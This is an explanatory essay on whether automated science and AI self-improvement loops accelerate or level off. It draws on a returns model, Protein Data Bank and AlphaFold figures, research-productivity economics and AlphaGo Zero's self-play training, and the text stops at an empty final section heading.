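# Whether automated science can speed itself up, and where such feedback loops level off

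## Why discovery might speed itself up, and what a plateau is

Researchers work with instruments, data and theories that earlier researchers left them, and use what they find to develop new instruments and theories. This makes science a feedback loop, meaning a process whose results improve the process itself. People have so far done most of the work in this loop. Since the early 1960s, some mathematicians, biologists and computer scientists have argued that machines could take over that work, and that discovery would then compound, because better machines would speed up the science that leads to still better machines.

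A system that learns from its own results can still almost stop improving, as AlphaGo Zero did at the board game Go. The program, made by DeepMind, began with random moves and learned through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. Each gain in strength gave it better games to learn from. It overtook the best human players, and then its progress leveled off over weeks of further play. Whether automated science would do the same depends partly on the arithmetic of the feedback loop and partly on what a given field can run out of.

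### The argument for compounding

The argument that discovery might speed itself up has four steps. First, better tools yield better data. A faster gene sequencer, for example, lets biologists measure things they could not measure before. Second, better data let researchers discard wrong theories and form new ones. Third, better theories yield better tools. Einstein's work on how atoms emit light led four decades later to the laser, which is now part of many microscopes and sequencers. Fourth, automation removes human delays. People sleep, apply for grants, wait for colleagues and need about twenty-five years of upbringing and schooling before they can do research. A closed loop is a system that proposes a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to choose the next test without a person in between. It has none of these delays, and its owners can copy it.

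Few people would dispute that tools, data and theories help improve one another. The argument that discovery might speed itself up depends mainly on automation, and on the assumption that waiting for people causes most of the delay in science.

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave an early version of this argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they would then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in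 1978.

Good tightened this reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), opens by quoting this passage and doubts its conclusion. The argument does have a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine starts a sequence of improvements, but the sequence explodes only if the improvements do not shrink or slow down. In 1962 Good had considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", which would leave people with little more than very useful machines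 for retrieving information. He called it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave little reason.

In the OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, Ross King, who builds robot scientists, and Hector Zenil make a more recent argument based on chess and Go. They observe that skill at these games forms a continuum from novice to grandmaster, and that programs progressed from one end to the other. If skill in science also forms a continuum, machines may progress from the simple research that robots already do to the work of an average scientist, and then to that of a Newton or a Darwin. King and Zenil add that science also suits machines because a problem in chemistry requires no knowledge of politics, and because nature, unlike an opponent in business or war, does not try to deceive. Once somebody has built one robot scientist, others could quickly build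 thousands.

The analogy supports the belief that machines will get better at science, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast. Chess programs took about four decades to go from weak play to beating the world champion. They improved because chip makers kept producing faster computers and engineers kept rewriting the programs, which played no part in their own redesign.

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, has turned the idea into a public goal. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, calls for AI systems that can do research highly autonomously and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. His method is to search widely. Human scientists pick the questions that look important; his "AI Scientist" would generate and check as many hypotheses as it could, important-looking or not, and expect some to matter. Early AI researchers thought brute force hopeless for chess,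 and they were wrong. Kitano then lists three reasons why science might not go the way of chess:

- The space of hypotheses is open-ended and possibly infinite. Go has around 10^170 positions, which is an enormous number but a finite one.
- Scientific knowledge and data are often ill-defined or inaccurate, whereas a set of coordinates describes a Go position completely.
- Testing a hypothesis usually takes an experiment, which costs time and money. A program can score a finished game at once.

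He thinks all three are manageable. In biomedicine, a system could begin with hypotheses of one fixed form, about which molecule interacts with which, and laboratories could automate the measurements until they keep up with the search. This plan is reasonable, but it works by making science more like a game. Hypotheses of a narrower form are easier to describe and test, but a machine may also run out of ones worth testing sooner, and then somebody has to supply a new form. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, including King and Kitano, make a similar distinction in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023) between small learning cycles, which machines can readily automate, and the larger cycle of a whole field, which produces the questions for the small ones. In the journal version, accepted in January 2026, Zenil, Tegner and colleagues write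 that people still curate the data and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

Despite all this, King is still confident that machines will win Nobel Prizes. "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10," he says in *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (Scientific American, October 2025). A fivefold range is about what one would expect when nobody knows how much automated discovery speeds up further discovery.

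### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The strength of the feedback can go into a single number. Let E be the total research effort spent so far, counted so that 200 people working for a year make twice as much as 100 people working for a year. Let C be research capability, the quality of the methods and machines that this effort has produced. Set both to 1 at the start and suppose that

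C = E^r

The exponent r, the returns parameter, is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of total effort. Doubling the effort multiplies capability by four if r = 2 and by about 1.4 if r = 0.5. A feedback loop forms if machines do the research and the effort they add each month is proportional to their capability, C.

For capability C to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the machines now work twice as fast as they did one doubling ago, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows.

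| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take under three years in the top row, five years in the middle row and 31 years in the bottom row. In all three rows, better machines speed up research, but progress accelerates only in the top row. In the bottom row, progress slows even though the feedback loop still works.

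In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use human population growth to explain r. More people can farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, so doubling the population has on average more than doubled output. The population was about 200 million in the year 0 and took about 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Davidson and colleagues time doublings of the input, here people, whereas the table above times doublings of capability, but the dividing line is r = 1 either way. They put r at around 1 for AI software, which is too close to that line to settle whether progress would accelerate.

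By 2000, when the population series ends, growth had been slowing for decades because families were having fewer children, even though food was more plentiful than ever. A loop needs its output to go back in as input, and we can't predict from r whether that will happen.

The formula also assumes that r is constant, which can't hold indefinitely if r is above 1. The doublings in the top row add up to about 41 months, after which capability would be infinite, so some limit must take effect before then. The simplest way to add one is to assume a maximum capability M and multiply growth at every moment by 1 − C/M. When C is well below M, this factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Near M, C can barely change, so the part of growth that depends on r settles at a fixed value while the factor approaches zero, and growth approaches zero with it whether r is 2, 1 or 0.5.

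Suppose r = 2 and the ceiling is 16 times the starting capability. The first three doublings then take about 13, 10 and 9 months, so each arrives sooner than the last until capability reaches half the ceiling. The climb from 8 to 15 times the starting capability, which is less than one further doubling, takes 16 months, and the loop never quite reaches 16. A run of shortening doublings is therefore good evidence that r has been above 1, but almost no evidence of where the ceiling lies. Davidson and colleagues likewise describe accelerating growth as only one part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually diminish and r drops below 1.

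### Five causes of a flat curve

A plateau is a stretch in which further rounds of the loop bring little or no measured gain. The ceiling M in the model stands for several different limits. Most of them can be overcome with the right remedy, so it matters which one is causing the plateau.

The only permanent plateau is one set by a task ceiling, the best result the task allows. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and more practice won't improve either player's result. Individual scientific problems can have ceilings too. The robot scientist that King and Zenil describe repeats its cycle until its resources run out or only one theory fits the evidence, and in the second case its task is complete. Science as a whole may have no such ceiling, or only a very distant one.

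A capacity ceiling is the best result that a given model, search budget or instrument can reach, and it lies below the best the task permits. A neural network of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information, and a telescope mirror of a given width cannot resolve details below a certain size. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good raised the possibility that a brain, real or artificial, becomes impossible to organise beyond a certain number of neurons, as a company can grow too large to manage. Researchers can detect a capacity ceiling by enlarging the model, search budget or instrument. If the curve starts to rise again, the task still allowed improvement.

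An input bottleneck occurs when one scarce input limits the pace even as everything else speeds up. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on growing cells. Machines that think infinitely fast would halve the project's length, but greater intelligence could then shorten it further only by finding a way around the cell growth. The scarce input may also be fresh information. Zenil and colleagues warn that a language model exploring science is bound by the data it learned from, and that excessive training on the same data could lead to model collapse, in which a model degrades by learning from material that adds nothing new. Salvaggio compares a sealed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which amplifies until only noise remains. The comparison fits systems that learn from their own unchecked output, but not AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of Go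 determined the result of every game it played.

That verdict comes from an evaluator, which is whatever judges each result in the loop: the rules of a game, a proof checker, a simulation, an experiment or a person. A weak evaluator passes bad results or misses good ones, and the system then learns to produce whatever passes. The loop's own scores may keep rising while real quality stands still, so only an outside check reveals the plateau. *MetaRSI / RSI2*, a preprint of September 2026, treats the evaluator as the decisive factor. In its census of 55 self-improvement loops, 53 fall on rungs 1 to 3 of a five-rung scale of how a field verifies its results. From this the preprint derives a law, "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." But the census covers only loops that people chose to build, and engineers naturally start where results are easy to check. It therefore can't settle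 whether a loop would fail in a field where nobody has seriously tried one.

The remaining cause lies in the measure. An examination on which everyone scores 100% can no longer register that some candidates are still learning.

### What a rating can register

The usual measure of strength in chess and Go is the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. It makes a good example because its formula shows what it can and cannot detect. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

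expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player's expected score against an equally rated opponent is 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91. After each game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a grandmaster gains almost nothing by beating a beginner.

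The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating of 3,000 has meaning only relative to other players in the same pool. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line means those odds are growing exponentially, and they can still be growing when the curve flattens. Ratings also become harder to measure as a player pulls ahead of the field. A player who scores 99% against an opponent leads by about 800 points, and one who scores 99.9% leads by about 1,200. In a 100-game match, the first will drop about one of the 100 available points and the second will probably drop none, which is weak evidence for telling them apart. Measuring the difference requires stronger opponents, and a program that is already better than everyone else can find them only among other versions of itself.

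Science has no measure as good as this. King and Zenil concede that there is no universally agreed way to measure scientific progress or productivity, so when the curve for a whole field goes flat, it can be unclear whether discoveries have stopped or are just no longer being counted.

### Improving the product and improving the improver

The model of doublings assumes that the thing being improved also does the research, which is not true of many loops. A laboratory might make better batteries every year by learning from the last batch, while its staff and equipment stay the same. The batteries improve, but the laboratory adds the same amount of effort each month, so progress does not accelerate even if r = 2. If the first doubling of quality takes 12 months, the next two take 17 and 24, because each needs about 1.4 times the effort of the one before. With r = 1, the three doublings take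 12, 24 and 48 months. High returns make a loop accelerate only if the gains also improve the process that produces them.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, using a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak recursive self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed framework and inevitably meets diminishing returns. The strong form improves the capability to improve, and might in principle continue without bound. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form. AlphaGo Zero is weak by definition, because people fixed its learning rule and network size beforehand, but in spirit it falls somewhere in between, because its better play produced better games to learn from. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a similar distinction. It finds that bounded self-refinement,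 which converges, is already in routine industrial use, while the open-ended kind is still limited by computing, collapse and the need for grounding in something outside the system.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test, called recursive gain, for whether a system has improved its own ability to improve. A system passes if it helps produce a successor that can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue through a line of successors. The paper notes that progress may speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, as in the model above. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 41% more effort than the last but still arrives sooner. That loop fails the test if "comparable" means another doubling, but passes if it means another step of the same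 absolute size, because the work per step then falls.

Gains can also be lost before they feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop using the strength of the feedback, the delay before an improvement returns as faster research, and "frontier hardness", the rate at which further improvement gets harder as capability advances. A fourth quantity, closure, reflects how much of the potential gain survives evaluation, training and deployment. A highly autonomous system may have low closure if most of what it produces fails its checks or never reaches the successor. The Scientific American article describes a test of 57 AI agents by Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues. The agents completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time, but a whole project, from idea to report, only 1% of the time. Thirteen steps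 in a row, each with an independent 70% chance of success, would also all succeed about 1% of the time. Agents have changed a great deal since 2025, so these rates are of historical interest, but failures still compound over many steps. Even at 95% per step, a chain of thirteen succeeds only about half the time.

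## Human science: protein structures and the rising cost of new ideas

Human science has run as a feedback loop for centuries, and the study of protein structures is one of the few fields that keep a good count of their discoveries. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Since 1971, a public archive called the Protein Data Bank has collected the shapes that biologists work out. Biologists filled the archive with the help of better instruments, DeepMind trained the AI system AlphaFold 2 on it, and biologists now use AlphaFold 2's predictions to work out more shapes.

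### Fifty years of filling an archive

For most of that time, the main method was X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify a protein, crystallize it, send X-rays through the crystal and calculate the positions of the atoms from the pattern of spots on a detector. The spots record how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and the calculation needs both. Researchers can often supply the missing information from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Each structure in the archive therefore made the structures of similar proteins easier to solve, decades before anyone trained an AI system on the archive.

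Better instruments also helped. Synchrotrons are particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. *The time revolution in macromolecular crystallography* recounts that the third generation of these machines let researchers use small crystals but also caused more radiation damage, which favoured deeply cooled crystals. Cooled crystals then yielded the structures of much of the cell's central machinery, including the ribosome, which builds proteins. *Starting at Go*, an account of how machine learning came to predict protein structures, credits cryo-electron microscopy with avoiding the bottleneck of crystallisation. Researchers using this method need no crystals. They freeze a protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph many copies of it with an electron beam and combine the pictures.

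The Protein Data Bank opened with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. The later totals below come from *PDB Statistics*, published by RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner.

| End of year | Structures in the archive | Growth since the row above | From electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 69 | | 0 |
| 1990 | 507 | 7.3-fold | 0 |
| 2000 | 13,583 | 27-fold | 21 |
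| 2010 | 69,486 | 5.1-fold | 320 |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 2.5-fold | 6,660 |
| 2025 | 245,392 | 1.4-fold (five years) | 31,320 |

The archive doubled about every two years in the 1990s and every seven to eight years in the 2010s. At the pace since 2020, doubling would take about ten years. Biologists added 15,730 structures in 2025, up from 9,243 in 2015, but the archive grew proportionally faster than the yearly additions. The count doesn't reflect that many recent entries are large complexes that nobody could have solved in 1995.

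### What AlphaFold 2 took from the archive

Calculating a protein's shape from physics alone takes too much computing, even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold 2 relies on accumulated data instead. It learned what folded proteins look like from the archive of known structures, and it uses evolutionary evidence to predict the shape of each new protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, they often change together as the protein evolves, even if they lie far apart along the chain. These paired changes show up when the sequences of related proteins from many species are lined up (a multiple sequence alignment).

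The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years since 1994. Its organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet made public, so no team can look up the answer. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold 2's results in the fourteenth round, CASP14, held in 2020. AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the protein backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, measured over the best-fitting 95% of the chain, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Its median error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms.

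The system trained on structures released by the end of April 2018, when the archive held around 140,000 entries. It also trained on its own predictions. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the archive and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences that had no experimental structure. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained the same kind of network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experimental structures. To stop the new network from simply copying the first, they gave it less information, for example by cropping the chains and thinning the alignments. The new network was considerably more accurate than the first.

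This retraining worked for reasons that do not hold for every system that learns from its own output. The network had learned from experimental structures to estimate its own errors, so its confidence estimates were useful for filtering its predictions. The extra sequences also added real evolutionary data that the first round of training had not used. But the team describes only one round of retraining, so it is unclear how soon further rounds would have stopped helping.

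### What the predictions give back

Experimenters soon began using AlphaFold 2. Crystallographers used its predictions as starting structures for molecular replacement, including for proteins with no solved relative, and microscopists used them to interpret blurred maps from cryo-electron microscopy. Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that finding one structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Once it has the alignment, AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of ordinary length. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now has more than 260 million predictions, roughly a thousand for every experimental structure in the archive. In 2026 its makers added almost two million confident predictions of protein complexes, according to The Scientist's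 *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, describes AI as a tool for building better tools, "with each spin of the flywheel amplifying the next." The archive's figures show little sign of this so far. Biologists released 11,479 structures in 2019, the last year before AlphaFold 2, and 37% more in 2025. Electron microscopy accounts for all of that gain, as its yearly output rose fivefold, from 1,451 to 7,240 structures in the RCSB PDB count, while the output of all other methods fell by about 15%. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* predicts that electron microscopy will match X-ray crystallography in yearly deposits by the end of 2026 or during 2027. But electron microscopy was growing even faster before AlphaFold 2, rising twelvefold between 2013 and 2019.

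Two plausible reasons explain why the predictions have had no visible effect on these numbers. First, researchers still have to make and purify every protein they want to study, and slow steps like these limit the pace of research once the calculation is easy. Second, a biologist who trusts a prediction may never do the experiment. In that case, the count of experimental structures understates how much biologists are learning, but the archive that later models need for training also grows more slowly than it otherwise would.

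### Where accuracy has stalled

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) recalls that early rounds of CASP tested whether predictions were useful at all, while recent rounds mostly test how close they are to making experiments unnecessary. For single proteins they are very close. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best predictions in the 2024 round got the overall fold of every protein right, and calls the progress since the previous round "subtle". This plateau is near a task ceiling, at least for the overall fold. Part of the remaining error may lie in the experiments, because predictions agreed less well with experimental structures of poor quality. Errors in those structures limit how small an improvement the assessment can detect.

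*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on complexes, in which several chains bind to one another. At CASP14, at least one team produced a successful model for 31% of the complexes. DeepMind then retrained AlphaFold on complexes, and at CASP15 the share rose to 90%. At CASP16, the leading teams predicted slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. This figure isn't comparable with the 90% because it uses a stricter standard and a different set of targets. Zhang and colleagues judge that accuracy improved moderately.

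Much of what remains difficult to predict has little evolutionary data behind it. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when an alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences, but going beyond about 100 brings only small gains. More sequences therefore hardly help with well-covered proteins, and the proteins that need them may have few relatives to find. Viral proteins, for example, often have thin alignments. Antibodies are harder still. An immune system can develop an antibody against a virus within weeks, so the two have no long shared history of paired changes for a network to use, and more sequencing can't provide one.

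Even so, the kozakovvajda group succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets without it, using a traditional docking method that tries a very large number of ways to fit two molecules together. There were only eight such targets, counting nanobodies, which are small antibodies, so this is weak evidence of a breakthrough. It does suggest that more search can replace some of the missing data.

Search helps only if a team can recognise a good model, and most teams are bad at this. Even the group best at ranking its own models picked its best for only about 60% of the complexes.

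RNA also folds into complicated shapes, but far fewer RNA structures are known than protein structures. The organisers of CASP write that deep learning usually predicts RNA structures no better than older methods do, and that both fail badly when no similar structure is known. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* finds that even the best models of several RNA chains bound together rarely get the overall arrangement right.

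In their call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP17, the CASP organisers describe a "performance plateau" in some key areas and ask for structures on which AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, struggles. This keeps the contest informative but makes scores hard to compare across years, because problems are dropped once new methods solve them. The first CASP17 results reached the press in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team ran several prediction engines side by side, added evolutionary data and selected among the results. Rankings only compare teams with each other, so a team can come first on immune complexes and still get many of them wrong.

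General-purpose AI agents seem to depend on the same stock of data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict protein structures on their own. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and far worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Progress may also depend on who still works on the problem. Google broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026 to concentrate on its Gemini models, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*.

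### Eighteen times as many researchers for the same progress

Protein science is a favourable case, with a shared archive and a clear test of success. If many fields have loops like this one, science as a whole might be expected to speed up. The best-known attempt to measure whether it has is by four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their method rests on one equation:

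growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means percentage growth per researcher. If 100 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and the same rate later takes 200, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, the economists divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This converts money spent on equipment into an equivalent number of people and keeps rising salaries from looking like extra effort.

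Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate held for decades, but sustaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 18. Later researchers designed chips on much better computers, which earlier chip research had made possible, yet each researcher contributed a smaller percentage gain. This feedback was too weak to make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

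Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept growing, but research on improving them expanded much faster. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease, where they measured progress in years of life saved.

For the United States economy, the output of research is productivity growth, meaning the economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) reports that the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose about 23-fold and the growth rate fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell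 about 41-fold, roughly 5% a year.

### Falling productivity and steady growth

It may seem odd that progress can stay exponential while researchers become so much less productive. The model C = E^r, which relates capability C to total past effort E, shows why there is no contradiction. In that model, capability grows each year by

growth rate of C = r × (this year's effort / E)

Dividing by this year's effort gives r / E, which is how economists define research productivity. Since E can only go up, research productivity must fall, whatever the value of r.

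Now suppose that research effort grows by 4% a year because the population grows, more people go to university and governments spend more on science. After a while, each year's effort settles at 4% of the total so far, and capability grows by r × 4% a year. That is 8% a year if r = 2 and 2% if r = 0.5. In both cases progress is exponential and research productivity falls by 4% a year, so falling research productivity is not evidence that r is below 1.

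The estimate of r is the growth rate of results divided by the growth rate of effort. For chips, effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so, so r is around 5. For the whole economy, productivity grew by somewhat under 2% a year and research effort by a little over 4%, so r is around 0.4.

Progress did not take off even in chip design, where returns were high, partly because denser chips did not produce more chip designers. Companies had to hire them from a slowly growing population. If chips could do the research themselves, the r of 5 for chip design would be far above the threshold at which progress accelerates, and the economy-wide r of 0.4 would be well below it. However, neither figure measures research capability directly. The figure for chips leaves out help from outside the industry, such as advances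 in optics and materials, and density is only one of the things that make a chip useful for research. The economy-wide figure includes many activities, such as hairdressing, that research barely affects.

### Disputes over what has become harder

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when output is measured as percentage growth, but questions why that should be the benchmark. Counting the transistors added gives a very different result. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for forty years, the number added each year grows about a millionfold. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the number added per researcher grows more than 50,000-fold. The case for percentages is that long-run growth is itself measured as a percentage, and many economic models had assumed that a constant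 number of researchers could sustain it. The evidence on chips counts strongly against that assumption, but it does not show that today's researchers achieve less than their predecessors in absolute terms.

Productivity statistics are also a crude measure of ideas. They leave out much of the value of free software, for instance, and they respond to oil prices and recessions as well as to research. A growing economy also makes more kinds of products, so each product might get no more researchers than before even as the total number of researchers multiplies. The studies of chips and crops avoid these problems because they follow one product at a time and count something physical. But progress often comes from replacing an old method with a new one, and a study that follows only the old method will find diminishing returns, a weakness the economy-wide figure does not have. Measuring protein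 science by structures solved per crystallographer, for example, would have missed AlphaFold 2. Because each kind of evidence is fairly strong where the other is weak, it is hard to blame the whole decline on measurement.

Misallocated effort surely explains some of the decline. Companies may spend research money on defending patents or copying rivals, and many teams may chase the same result at once. But for misallocation to explain all of the decline in chips, about 17 of every 18 researchers would have to be adding nothing, in an industry where wasteful firms lose money. Duplication between teams is the more plausible of these two causes, and it would also affect automated research if thousands of copies of one system pursued the same ideas.

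*Draft for comment*, an essay on whether progress must slow down, contrasts the economist Robert Gordon, who expects growth to end, with Tyler Cowen, who thinks the United States has used up its easy gains but will eventually recover. The essay argues that many readers have misunderstood the study by Bloom and colleagues, and that ideas can get harder to find without growth stagnating. The equation supports this, since growth continues as long as research effort rises fast enough. Others blame institutions, arguing that cautious funders and growing paperwork may have made research less productive than it could be. Yet research productivity also fell in chip making and seed breeding, where private firms do much of the work under different rules. Better institutions would still help, but one reform could not offset a continuing decline for good. At 5% a year, research productivity halves about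 every 14 years, so a reform that doubled it would make up for about 14 years of decline.

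## AlphaGo Zero: how self-play improved and where it flattened

AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data through self-play, whereas the protein archive grows only as fast as laboratories solve structures. DeepMind trained one neural network this way for three days and a larger one for 40 days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and both learning curves.

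In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws.

### How each round improves the next

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network outputs a list of probabilities, p, and a single number, v. The list has one probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus passing) and serves as a first guess at which are worth playing. The number v estimates the game's result for the player about to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random network settings, so both outputs are useless at first.

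The search program then explores what might happen next. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move of the game. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of possible moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

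Q + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. A move with a high P is tried early, even before it has any results. As N grows, the second part of the formula shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rated most probable and drops those that turn out badly.

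After 1,600 simulations, the search has tried some moves far more often than others. Each move's share of the tries becomes its probability in a new set, π, which usually favors much stronger moves than p does. The program picks its move from π and chooses each side's moves this way until the game ends or one side resigns. The winner's positions get the label z = +1 and the loser's get z = −1.

Training then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the loss

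l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves. Each of the three terms has its own purpose:

- (z − v)² penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. If the network gave v = 0.8 and the player lost, the penalty is 3.24. If it gave v = −0.5, the penalty is only 0.25.
- −Σ π log p penalizes the network for disagreeing with the search. Suppose the search put 70% on a move to which the network had given 5%. That move adds 2.1 to the loss, and would add only 0.25 if the network had also given it 70%.
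- c‖θ‖² penalizes large settings, which makes it harder for the network to memorize particular games. The constant c is 0.0001, so this term has a mild effect.

Each training step uses 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The winner generates the next games, 25,000 at a time. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that each iteration improves the program slightly.

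### Why the search can keep teaching the network

The network evaluates a position in one pass, while the search can play out the consequences. Suppose a move captures three stones but loses a larger group eight moves later. A weak network may rate the capture highly because the loss hasn't happened yet. Once the search has followed the line far enough, the group is gone, and even a weak network can rate the position as bad. That result lowers the capture's average value, and training then makes the network less likely to favor it. In the next game, the search starts with the updated network and can use its simulations on deeper problems.

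*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the share of tries the search gives each move approximates the solution to an optimization problem. In that problem, the program shifts probability toward moves with better estimated results but is penalized for departing from the network's own probabilities. Each round therefore produces a limited correction that the network can learn from.

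Search can also fail to correct the network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves on the network only if the estimates of who is winning are accurate enough. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, point out that training may not improve the network if the search leaves some available moves untried. A strong move that starts with a probability near zero might then never be tried. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the probabilities for the current move, with a weight of 25%, so that any move may be tried.

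Even when every correction works, the search may eventually have none left to make. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the training converges toward a fixed point, a network whose move probabilities the search would no longer change. That network could still make mistakes that 1,600 simulations are too few to expose.

The other half of the training signal is the result of each game, and how informative it is depends on the opponent's strength. A result carries a full bit of information when the players are equal, but only about 0.08 bits when one side wins 99% of the time, because the outcome was almost certain beforehand. Self-play always provides an equal opponent, from the first random games to superhuman ones, so nobody has to find a stronger one as the program improves.

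In self-play, the network plays a copy that shares its blind spots, so if neither side can exploit a weakness, no game will reveal it. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, ran into a related problem when they rebuilt the system at Facebook. Early in training, their network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. They fixed this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. The rules of Go can correct a wrong forecast only if the game is finished, so AlphaGo Zero's designers guarded against premature resignation by having 10% of games played to the end and checking how often a side would have resigned a game it could have won.

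### The three-day and 40-day runs

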